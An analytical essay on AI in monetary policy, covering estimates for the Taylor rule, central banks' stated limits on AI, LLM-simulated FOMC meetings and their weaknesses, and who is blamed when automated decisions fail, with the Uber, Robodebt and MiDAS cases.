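Everybody in this example agrees about inflation, yet their answers differ by up to 2.5 points, or ten ordinary quarter-point changes. They disagree entirely about how much the economy could sustainably produce and what the neutral rate is. Nobody can observe either number, so both have to be estimated, although statisticians can measure what the economy actually produces. ECB staff estimates of the neutral rate run from 1.75% to 2.5% depending on the method, a spread of three quarter-point changes.

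In his August speech at the Jackson Hole symposium, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) gave this as a reason not to bind himself. He wished policymakers could rely on a simple function like the Taylor rule, "but our knowledge just doesn't extend that far". He argued that they see activity but can only infer what is happening to supply.

His own figures show how far a committee may depart from the formula. He put inflation over the previous 12 months at 3.7% and described the labour market as consistent with full employment, which suggests an output gap near zero. The rule then gives 6.55% with a neutral rate of 2%, and 5.05% with a neutral rate of 0.5%. In September the FOMC raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4%, by a unanimous vote, according to IANS's *US Fed sets up AI task force to guide policy*. The rule would give a rate in that range if the neutral rate were about −0.7%.

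The committee may still have been right. The rule treats all inflation alike, but some of this inflation came from a war that had pushed up costs, and higher interest rates cannot reverse that. A committee that expects the effect to pass has a reason to respond less. But it may also be making excuses. By Warsh's count, inflation had been above target for 65 months, and a committee can find a special reason to respond less in almost any month.

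One of the main arguments for rules is that they leave a central bank less room for excuses. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic version in 1977. A central bank that decides afresh each time will be tempted to promise low inflation and then, once employers and workers have agreed on wages, to allow a bit more to create jobs. People learn to expect this and set higher wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation without any extra jobs. A rule that the bank could not break would remove the temptation. Even a rule that it can break, if published, gives outsiders something to compare its decisions with. Many economists who would never let a formula set the rate still want the bank to explain why it departed from one.

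AI could help with parts of the formula, for example by giving a faster reading of current inflation, but its effect on the economy makes the output gap and the neutral rate, neither of which can be observed, harder to estimate. If AI has raised what the economy can sustainably produce by 1% more than estimated, the output gap is a point lower than it seems and the rule's rate should be half a point lower. If a rush to build data centres has raised the neutral rate by one point, the rule's rate should be one point higher. Lane considers the net effect on the neutral rate uncertain.

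The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* argues that the Fed should follow a rule, as one would expect from a think tank that favours limited government. Credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by roughly a factor of ten, so a central bank that bases policy on one of them gives itself more discretion, because it can pick the estimate that suits it and still look objective. This is a fair warning about forecasts of AI's effects, but it applies less to a model like the ECB's forest, whose predictions for the next few months can soon be checked against the data. A strict rule would also leave room for discretion, because somebody has to choose a value for the neutral rate.

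A central bank could train a model on past meetings and have it propose a rate. The model would learn what committees tended to do in given conditions, including their mistakes and how they weighed inflation against unemployment. Its proposals may be useful for checking whether a decision is consistent with past ones, but agreement with past committees is a poor measure of whether a rate is right.

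### The meeting and the speech

The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates for the euro area. Lane describes using AI in the weeks before its meetings mainly as something the ECB aims to do. Software would scan economic indicators, market movements, news, satellite images and social media, and summarise them for the economists. After the meeting, it would help process and file the documents. The ECB plans to move from experiments to systematic use during 2026 and 2027.

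The software has no authority in that arrangement, but summarizing the news gives it some influence over the agenda, because members cannot discuss a development they haven't heard of. Human assistants have always had this influence too, but a committee can ask them why a report left something out, and can learn over the years which of them tend to play down bad news.

Axios reports that before taking office, Warsh built two bots, "Milton" and "Tobin", from the collected works of the economists Milton Friedman and James Tobin, and asked them about current issues. Friedman and Tobin disagreed about a great deal, so consulting both seems wiser than consulting one. Still, a bot's answer about the 2026 economy is a guess at what a dead economist would have thought, and no one can check it.

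Staff at Germany's Bundesbank use an AI tool the bank developed to check whether its president's speeches will sound hawkish (inclined towards higher rates) or dovish (inclined towards lower ones). The president, Joachim Nagel, who is also a member of the Governing Council, said in November 2025 that AI does not write the speeches. Koranyi reports in *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* that investment banks have built similar tools to look for hints in central bankers' words. UBS claims that shifts in tone at the ECB and the Fed precede changes in interest rates, sometimes by several months.

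One model now helps to adjust a speech that other models will analyse. This is sensible when a clumsy phrase can move markets, but removing every accidental hint could also leave investors' models with less information. The Bundesbank can compare the tool's assessment with how traders react, but no one can check in the same way whether the speech gives the real reasons for the vote.

### Where officials draw the line

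Official statements about AI agree that people should decide, but give different reasons. In *Artificial intelligence and central banks*, Zhang (2025) speaks for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, and draws on the AI chapter of its 2024 annual report. He welcomes AI for analysing data and for estimating current growth and inflation before official figures appear. He calls human judgement "indispensable" because language models invent facts, reason badly about what would have happened otherwise, and often cannot show how they reached an answer. His criticism of their reasoning describes the models of 2024 and 2025 and is quickly becoming outdated, but the lack of explanation is a more lasting problem because a more accurate forecast can be just as opaque.

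According to Finextra, Edward Robinson, chief economist of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, believes language models cannot yet credibly explain their own predictions. Central banks rely on structural models, which set out in equations how, say, higher interest rates reduce spending and then prices. A committee can use such a model to estimate what would happen under a different rate and trace the result back through the equations. Robinson would use AI in "satellite" models that supply particular estimates to the central structural model.

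He also concedes that central banks failed to foresee how long inflation would last after the pandemic, which has cast doubt on the usefulness of their models. This weakens his argument more than he admits. A structural model always comes with a causal explanation, and in this case the explanation was wrong. But that failure doesn't make a model with no explanation any better at predicting what inflation will do if the committee raises the rate. A forecasting model trained on past data doesn't isolate the effect of a rate rise, because in that data rates usually rose when inflation was already rising. A careless reader could conclude from the same data that higher rates cause inflation.

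The Bank of Russia sets the most definite limit on AI. Its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said in April 2026 that AI helps with routine operations and with analysing information, but that the bank doesn't use it in monetary policy discussions or decisions, according to www1.ru's *Nabiullina sets boundaries for AI*. At the same meeting the bank cut its key rate by half a percentage point to 14.5%. Her statement is less clear about whether AI helps prepare the papers the board considers, since the bank uses it to analyse information.

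Warsh has pressed hardest for wider use of AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026), relaying a reporter's post from October, quotes him as expecting better forecasts to "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy". For now he has kept the usual method of studying official statistics and moving the short-term rate. He has created five task forces to review the Fed's work, one of which is due to report on AI, productivity and jobs by the end of 2026. He has said that the task forces' recommendations have no bearing on current decisions.

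Warsh told a Fed conference in November that "humans must be the deciders" (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). He was speaking about AI in general and did not comment on interest rates, so his remark doesn't establish a rule for the FOMC. His staff had by then drawn up three scenarios for AI's effect on the economy: shared prosperity, growth with job losses, and a slump after AI falls short of expectations. He warned that these are not forecasts and that some other outcome will probably prove the most accurate (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Neither article describes a model deciding how much to prepare for each scenario.

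### Why nobody can score the committee

Some of these positions would be easier to assess if economists could show that committees using AI set rates better than committees without it, or better than AI alone. Researchers have simulated rate-setting committees with language models, but the quality of real rate decisions is hard to measure for several reasons.

The FOMC meets eight times a year, and Warsh has raised the possibility of six. Each decision takes a year or more to have its full effect on inflation, and by then the committee has made several others and energy prices have changed for unrelated reasons. No one can separate the effect of the March vote from that of the June vote by looking at the inflation rate alone.

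The bank's decision also changes the outcome that would have tested the advice. Suppose a model predicts 4% inflation unless the bank acts, so the bank raises its rate and inflation comes in at 2.5%. The forecast may have been right, or it may have been too high and led to a rate rise that needlessly put people out of work. The selective labels problem in bail is similar, but researchers there can compare the records of strict and lenient judges to help correct for it, and a central bank's rate decisions offer no such comparison.

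Investors react to interest rate decisions before the Fed makes them, which creates what Warsh calls a "hall-of-mirrors problem". They watch the Fed for hints, and bond prices move when they think they have found one. If the Fed then treats bond prices as independent news about the economy, it is partly seeing the effect of its own hints. A model trained on market prices would make the same mistake faster. It could even appear to predict the right rate with great accuracy when it had only learned what traders expected the committee to do.

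Finally, members may weigh inflation and unemployment differently. Imagine that they judge an outcome by adding up squared misses:

Loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − 4.1)²

The weight λ expresses how much they mind missing on unemployment compared with missing on inflation. Suppose everyone agrees that raising the rate would lead to 2.5% inflation and 5.1% unemployment, while holding it would lead to 3.2% and 4.3%. The loss is 0.25 + λ if they raise it and 1.44 + 0.04λ if they hold. A member should vote to raise if their λ is below about 1.24 and to hold if it is above that. AI might improve all four forecasts, but that would not determine what λ should be.

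Warsh rejects the idea that the Fed's two goals, stable prices and maximum employment, conflict over the medium term, since high inflation also harms workers. He may be right about the medium term, but a committee facing an energy shock still has to decide how quickly to bring inflation down, and in the example, doing so faster puts more people out of work in the meantime.

A bank can therefore measure complementarity only for pieces of the process, such as forecasting inflation or summarising interviews.

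### A record of the analysis

In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Elisa Mustacchi (2026) argues that a bank has to answer for how a decision is prepared as well as for the vote. She thinks officials take too much comfort from the difference between supporting a decision and making it, because a system that affects which risks a bank notices also affects the reasoning that follows. Voting members may hold all the formal authority and still be unable to trace where a crucial estimate came from.

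This is more serious because central banks are independent. Governments let them set rates without political orders, and in exchange the banks must explain themselves, in the ECB's case mainly to the European Parliament. A bank can't explain an assessment that its own staff don't understand. Mustacchi also doubts that a human in the loop is enough unless that person can understand, question and reject what the system produces.

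Her remedy is traceability. When AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what happened. With invented figures, a record of the kind she asks for might look like this:

| What the record should contain | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What the system produced | Core inflation probably between 2.4% and 2.8%, compared with a staff projection of 2.2% |
| Who reviewed it | Two named economists in the forecasting team |
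| What limits they found | Wage data missing for one large country |
| Whether they questioned or overrode it | They kept 2.2%, expecting a rise in travel prices to reverse |
| Who took responsibility for its use | The head of forecasting |

She does not ask banks to publish every output. If a parliamentary committee wanted to know why a projection had been too low, it could ask for the entry and discover that a model had flagged the problem and that two people had overruled it for a stated reason. Warsh's acceptance that responsibility for years of high inflation lies "squarely with the central bank" is admirable, but Congress can't learn from it which estimate failed or whether the Fed would make the same error again.

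The record would have a second use that Mustacchi doesn't mention. It would preserve the model's forecast beside the adjusted one, and a bank needs both to learn whether its economists' overrides help. Forty entries would be too few to settle the question, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

Her proposal doesn't define "material", so a bank could avoid a lot of paperwork by deciding that a model was only background. Economists who know that every override will go on file may also become reluctant to override the model, since following it is easier to defend afterwards. And because the record covers only what a system produced, it can miss misleading omissions in an AI summary. If the software drops a company's remark about an approaching shortage, nothing in the summary would alert the reviewer. To catch that, the bank would have to keep the transcripts and have someone, preferably someone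 who was on the call, compare a sample of them with the summaries.

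## Simulated rate-setting committees

A central bank can't rerun a meeting with different members, or under more political pressure, to see whether the vote changes. Several research groups have tried to work around this by having language models play the members. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate each of the FOMC's twelve voters and compare the results with 218 real meetings.

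### How a simulated meeting runs

1. The software gathers what was public before the meeting, including economic figures as they stood at the time, the Fed's previous statement, news and members' speeches. For current meetings it also searches for local business news and writes its own version of the Beige Book, the Fed's report on conditions in its 12 districts.
2. Each agent gets a persona based on a real member's biography, policy leanings and public statements, with recent speeches counting most. The simulated Kevin Warsh, for example, is strict about inflation in principle but thinks current conditions justify lower rates.
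3. Each agent privately recommends a rate, gives reasons and reports how confident it is.
4. The chair names the main dilemma without suggesting a rate. The members then give their reading of the economy, the most junior first, also without naming a rate.
5. The chair sums up, and in a second round the members state the rates they now prefer.
6. The chair proposes one rate and may revise it if enough members object. If fewer than half of the members then vote against it, it becomes the decision. If a majority does, the outcome is the median of the members' preferred rates.

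A formula sets how far an argument moves an agent. An agent with confidence *c* has a margin of uncertainty of 25 × (1 − *c*)/*c* basis points, which is 25 points at 50% confidence and about 4 at 85%. The agent treats each argument as a noisy signal, and moves further towards it when less certain of its own view. Suppose a colleague argues for a rate 20 points higher than the agent's own, and the argument's margin of uncertainty is 25 points. An agent at 50% confidence moves by 10 points, and one at 85% moves by less than one point. In runs for April 2026, the agents' average confidence was between 80% and 85%, so arguments may have had little effect on them.

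Kazinnik and Sinclair measure what discussion adds by putting the same opening opinions through a voting model without any conversation. The chair proposes the median, and members vote for it if it is close enough to their own view. The computer repeats this 10,000 times with small random changes to members' beliefs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and takes the median result.

### The test on 218 meetings

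The meetings run from February 2000 to June 2026. Errors are in basis points, and "direction" means correctly predicting a rise, a cut or no change.

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Direction right | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 | 92% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 | 91% |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 | 0% |
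| Simple Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 | 66% |

In this conditional test, the researchers reset the simulation before every meeting, giving the agents the actual rate and the Fed's actual last statement, however wrong the simulation was about the previous meeting. Starting from the actual rate makes a small error easy to achieve, because the Fed usually leaves its rate unchanged. The simulated committee came within 25 basis points of the real decision 94% of the time, compared with 88% for assuming no change.

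The 74 meetings at which the rate moved are better evidence. At those meetings, the simulated committee's error was about a third of the error from either the Taylor rule or assuming no change. But the test includes no comparison with futures prices, which investors use to predict the Fed's next move and which would be harder to beat.

The simulation was least accurate when the Fed changed rates most sharply. Its error exceeded 25 basis points at 12 meetings, and at eight of those the simulated committee moved rates in the right direction but not far enough. In 2022 the Fed raised its rate by 75 basis points at four meetings in a row. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that the simulated committee chose rises of 50 basis points instead, but the rates in their table imply rises of only about 23 to 38.

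In an unconditional test, the simulation starts each meeting from the rate and statement it produced at the previous one, so errors can build up. Kazinnik and Sinclair presented such a test, covering 214 meetings, at an ECB conference in March 2026. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, the ECB economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) noted that accuracy was "much lower" in this test. Some of the drop may come from poorer data, since the agents had only annual economic figures, and for meetings in the first half of a year these came from the year before. But simulating a whole year of decisions requires chaining meetings together like this, and the error of 8.3 points is little guide to how well that works.

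### Does the model remember the answers?

As with PaLM's inflation forecasts, the simulation could score well from memory. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o what the FOMC had decided at each meeting, without giving it economic data, it was right 97% of the time.

They give two reasons to think that the simulation didn't rely on recalling outcomes. The average error was 8.2 points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 after, a difference that could easily be chance. Also, nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, such as the emergency cut of March 2020. If the model had simply been recalling outcomes, it should have got those right.

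The results on direction are less reassuring. The simulated committee got the direction right for 78% of the 23 meetings from 2023 to 2026, the latest period in the breakdown, compared with 92% of all earlier meetings. The model's memory of the earlier decisions may have helped it. Or the recent decisions may have been harder to predict, since accuracy was almost as low (79%) from 2015 to 2019, a period the model could remember.

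Only forecasts made before a meeting can settle this. In April 2026 the researchers recorded a prediction that the Fed would cut rates that month and raise them in June, and it did neither. After they corrected the software, it got both meetings right, but by then the outcomes were known.

The paper forecasts a rate of 3.58% for the July meeting, which counts as no change, and the Fed did leave its rate at 3.5% to 3.75%. But the paper's political experiment simulates the same meeting with newer data, and without any pressure the committee settles on 3.81%. That counts as predicting a rise, because the paper defines a change as a move of at least 12.5 basis points.

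A simulation can also predict the rate correctly but misjudge how individual members will vote. In the runs for 2026, the simulated Neel Kashkari was among the members who most often dissented in favour of a cut. At the real July meeting, Kashkari dissented in favour of a rise, according to Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents* (2026). The simulated Lisa Cook also leaned towards cuts, but the real Cook voted for a rise in October. The personas dated from the spring, and people change their minds as inflation changes. Still, an experiment on how the committee's membership affects its decisions needs to simulate the individual members accurately.

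### Political pressure

In the first of three experiments, the President demands a cut of a full percentage point at the July 2026 meeting. The researchers applied this pressure in two ways and ran each version five times.

Private pressure affected only the chair's proposal. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the President wanted, the committee ended at 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. At least ten of the eleven other members voted against the proposal, so the median of their preferred rates took effect. This result depends a lot on the researchers' rules, which changed the chair's proposal without giving the chair any new argument for it. The other members therefore had no reason to change their minds.

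When the pressure was public, every member knew about the President's campaign, and the committee set a rate about 10 points lower than under private pressure, although the campaign contained no economic news. When the President instead demanded a rise of one percentage point, the rate went up by about 11 points. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can block a chair who has given in to the President, but cannot filter out pressure that changes what the members want.

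That conclusion is logically sound, but whether real governors would move a tenth of the way towards a President's demand is much less certain. A language model may drift towards any number in its instructions, which would also produce shifts of similar size in both directions.

An earlier draft shows how an assumption can be mistaken for a finding. In it, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated the July 2025 meeting, and the committee was unanimous. At the real meeting, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for a cut. The simulated Waller dissented in 88% of runs after the researchers weakened the chair and gave him a career motive for wanting lower rates. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026), a feature about Sinclair's work there, presents this as the AI members splitting in the same direction as the real ones. Sinclair was more careful in a podcast interview with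 Diggle and Bartholomew, *Can AI simulate the Fed?* (2025), saying that the research does not confirm that political pressure caused the real dissents.

### Replacing four members

In the second experiment, three committees face the same stagflation scenario, in which unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.4% while core inflation stays above 3%. One committee has the actual members of mid-2026. In the other two, four of the twelve seats go to former policymakers known as hawks or doves.

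| Committee | Rate at the end of 2026 | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| With four hawks | 4.06% | +43 basis points |
| Actual members | 2.96% | −66 |
| With four doves | 2.38% | −124 |

The gap between the hawkish and dovish committees is 168 basis points. The effect of replacing four members with hawks is 110 basis points compared with the actual committee, though the paper at one point gives it as 168. At the first meeting, the added hawks wanted a rate only 37 basis points higher than the added doves did. The gap grew because each meeting started from the rate set at the previous one.

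Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that appointments matter far more than who chairs the committee (about 2 points) or whether its legal goal includes employment (about 6 points). The ranking may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the differences. The effect of appointments accumulated over four chained meetings in a scenario designed to be divisive, while the other two figures are averages for single meetings that start from a fixed or historical rate. A note in the paper's appendix, apparently left over from an earlier version, reports that the chair's influence on the response to an oil shock grew to 62.5 points when meetings were chained.

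The simulation also gives the chair few ways to influence the decision, because the members choose only a number. Holm-Hadulla objected that central banks also decide what to say, how large their usual steps should be, what to signal about future rates and whether to buy bonds. When people vote on a single number, the median member's choice can beat any alternative, but when they vote on two or more issues, there may be no option that does.

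Suppose three members choose between raising the rate with mild wording (A), holding it with tough wording (B) and holding it with mild wording (C). The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the committee votes on two packages at a time, the last one introduced wins, so a chair who sets the order can decide the result. Kazinnik and Sinclair estimate that the chair's power over the agenda is normally worth about 4 basis points, but that estimate cannot include this kind of power.

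Real committees do split over wording. Four FOMC members dissented in April 2026, but only one wanted a different rate, according to Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent*. The other three objected to a phrase suggesting that the next move would be a cut.

### Removing the discussion

In the third experiment, the researchers removed parts of the meeting. Without discussion, the simulation matched the Fed's decisions slightly better. Its average error was 8.0 points, compared with 8.3 for the same meetings with discussion. On a sample of 60 meetings, removing either the round on the economy or the chair's opening raised dissent by about 40% and made no clear difference to accuracy. Kazinnik and Sinclair infer that discussion helps a committee agree but does not improve its forecasts.

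They can infer this only about a committee whose members have almost nothing to tell one another. As Holm-Hadulla pointed out, every agent reads the same data and reports, and the agents differ only in their personas. A real regional president may have spent the week talking to employers who are about to cut jobs, and the others find out at the meeting. The experiment leaves out this private information, and sharing it is the most obvious way for discussion to improve a decision.

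The finding is also new. Holm-Hadulla's slides on the March version report that the discussing committee's error was 29% lower than that of the model without discussion. In the July version, it was slightly higher. Other results changed too. In an earlier version, a renewed oil shock raised the simulated rate in September 2026 by roughly 40 points, but in the July version the increase was 4 points under Jerome Powell and 12 under Warsh. Kazinnik and Sinclair acknowledged in March that the results depend partly on the wording of the instructions and the choice of model.

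### Two other simulated committees

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) uses two hawkish, two dovish and three neutral agents, none of which represents a real person. Each agent reads recent inflation and unemployment figures, the last two rate decisions and a summary of the Beige Book, then predicts a rise, a cut or no change. The agents then see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own, for up to ten rounds, until they all agree or the majority wins.

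Takano and colleagues tested this on 60 meetings, excluding any with the same decision as the meeting before or after. The agents correctly predicted 7 of 15 rises, 20 of 30 holds and 4 of 15 cuts, or 52% overall. Always predicting a hold would have scored 50%. However, the agents never mistook a rise for a cut.

The 52% result is lower than Kazinnik and Sinclair's 91% partly because it comes from a harder selection of meetings and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. Kazinnik and Sinclair's agents also read the Fed's previous statement, in which the committee often hints at what it will do next.

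Takano and colleagues' agents scored slightly better with debate than without it. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses, was 0.48 with debate and 0.42 without, but with only 60 meetings the difference could be chance. By the paper's own counts, "hold" answers rose from 234 of 420 individual answers before the debate to 296 afterwards, which contradicts its conclusion that debate reduced the agents' tendency to predict no change. As in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, discussion moved the agents closer to agreement.

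In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave five simulated FOMC members three options drafted by an economist agent. The simulated committee's decision matched the real one at six of the eight meetings in 2018. The Fed alternated between holding and raising its rate that year, so guessing that pattern would have got all eight right. Some agents also voted differently from the people they represented, and one matched its counterpart's vote only 37.5% of the time.

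Seok and colleagues suspected that their model's training data included accounts of these meetings. They instructed the model to forget what it knew about one of them, and took its mostly wrong answers to a follow-up question as a sign that this had worked. But an instruction doesn't delete anything from a model, so it may change only what the model writes, while the knowledge still influences how the agents vote.

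### Why predicting a committee is different from replacing it

The Breakdown's newsletter *SimFOMC* argues from Kazinnik and Sinclair's results that an AI that predicts the FOMC's votes this well is ready to replace it, because people are replaceable to the extent that they are predictable.

If a machine made every decision exactly as the committee would, its interest rates would be as good as the committee's, but no better. The test counts any departure from the committee's decisions as an error, even one that avoids a mistake. In January 2022, with inflation already high, the simulated committee's decision was to raise the rate by about 30 basis points. The Fed waited until its next meeting. Many critics think the Fed started too late and would see the simulated decision as an improvement, but the test counts it among the 12 largest errors. The score measures only the distance between the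 two decisions, so it can't show which was better.

The simulation's decisions differed most from the real committee's in 2008, 2020 and 2022, when a wrong interest rate could have done the most damage.

The simulation also depends on the committee it would replace. Before each meeting, the agents receive a rate and a statement that real people produced, and their personas come from real people's speeches. Without those people, the agents would have to work from their own previous decisions, as in the unconditional test, and from increasingly old speeches. Even the unconditional test is a poor guide to how they would perform, because it gives the agents the economic history that followed from the Fed's actual decisions. A different interest rate in 2005 would have led to different inflation and unemployment in 2007.

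Sinclair told Diggle and Bartholomew that handing decisions to AI agents would be "a very scary direction". One of her reasons was that the agents can learn only from the current members, and she would not necessarily want those same people on the committee for life.

### What simulated committees are good for

Sinclair compares the simulation to a flight simulator and stresses that it is not yet a forecasting tool, according to George Washington University. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the simulation sound easier to test than it is. Engineers can check a flight simulator against a real aircraft, but nobody will ever see how the FOMC of 2026 would have voted with four different members.

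Researchers can still use a simulated committee to find out which rules are worth debating. Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 meetings under different voting rules, including one that required unanimity, and the average error stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 points. This suggests that voting rules matter little when members broadly agree, and that reformers should look at how the rules work in a crisis. Sinclair would also like to test the rota that decides which regional presidents vote in a given year. Such experiments can show how a rule works under stated assumptions, and their results deserve more confidence if they hold when the model and wording change.

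She has also suggested adjusting the rules of discussion until the simulated committee's decisions come closer to those of the voting model, which she treats as a standard of rational choice. That would be a mistake if the aim is better policy, because the voting model starts from the same opinions as the discussion. If most members have misjudged inflation, combining their opinions rationally will not correct the error.

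Rehearsal is a more modest use and probably the safest. Before a meeting, a central bank's staff could put a draft proposal to simulated members to see what objections come back, or ask how the committee might respond if oil prices jumped. Diggle and Bartholomew's employer, the investment company Aberdeen, has been exploring AI agents that play devil's advocate in its meetings. A simulated member's objection is useful even if the real member would never have raised it, because the staff can judge it against the data.

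## Who is blamed when a decision made with AI goes wrong

When a decision made with AI harms someone, investigators and courts look for a person who could have prevented it. Often they blame whoever was closest to the machine at the time. But sometimes nobody was close to it, because the institution had removed human review to save money.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. This differs from a responsibility gap because people find someone to blame, though not always fairly.

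On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two operators to one.

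Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, since an operator watching the road would probably have had time to brake. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people cannot watch for a rare event for long, and Uber's managers chose to rely on one person doing that for hours. The managers had much more control over the risk than she did, and none of them faced a criminal charge.

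### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's 2015–2019 program for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, had no operator to blame. It used simple arithmetic and so counts as AI only in the loosest sense, but it is relevant because officials deliberately removed people from a decision that staff used to make.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights it covered. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the system would calculate that she owed money.

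The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only prompted a review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so people would have to respond online.

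The trial runs had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the inquiry called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. Removing staff explains the scale of the harm but does not fully explain the errors. In 2015 the department had run a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still raised debts from tax data if nobody replied. An officer who had to apply the averaging rule would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Under the old system, officers protected people because they had the time and authority to find out what those people had actually earned.

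Many people could have stopped the scheme. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly said no new legislation was needed. In January 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department running the scheme, warning that her staff were misleading her about averaging and that the government was raising debts that did not exist. Nobody acted on the warning, and Taylor resigned that July, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the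 law, and that it continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019.

Taxpayers have paid most of the bill. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Some of the scheme's victims killed themselves. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although officials had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion.

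The officials involved faced much lighter consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* reports that twelve current and former public servants broke the service's code of conduct 97 times in total. The four who still worked there received penalties ranging from reprimands to demotions, and those who had resigned or retired received none. Two former heads of the department running the scheme accounted for 25 of the breaches. The welfare group ACOSS reports that the inquiry's only consequence for them was having to disclose the findings if they seek government work again. The commission's *Part A* explains that Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former agency heads.

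The royal commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case and key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in court. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister, as SBS reports.

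The frontline staff closest to the Robodebt system largely escaped blame, and Taylor won praise, so the case was not a moral crumple zone. Ministers, managers and lawyers shared the responsibility, and each could cite someone else's assurance. The Australian Public Service Commission found that when people raised concerns and received assurances, too few checked whether anyone had acted on them.

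The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them. The commission also recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programs. This is a more modest change than creating an auditor, but Taylor, a frontline employee, had identified the scheme's central error nearly three years before it ended.

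### MiDAS in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which determined who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those had been wrongly flagged. Some innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

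The error rate was lower in another set of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a review of about 28,000 cases. The agency reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had re-examined that year.

In a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Robert Charette reported that 85% of the fraud findings MiDAS made by itself were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement probably explains much of the difference, though the employees may also have handled clearer cases. Even so, a review process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong is a very poor safeguard, and under a "human in the loop" rule those cases would have counted as properly reviewed.

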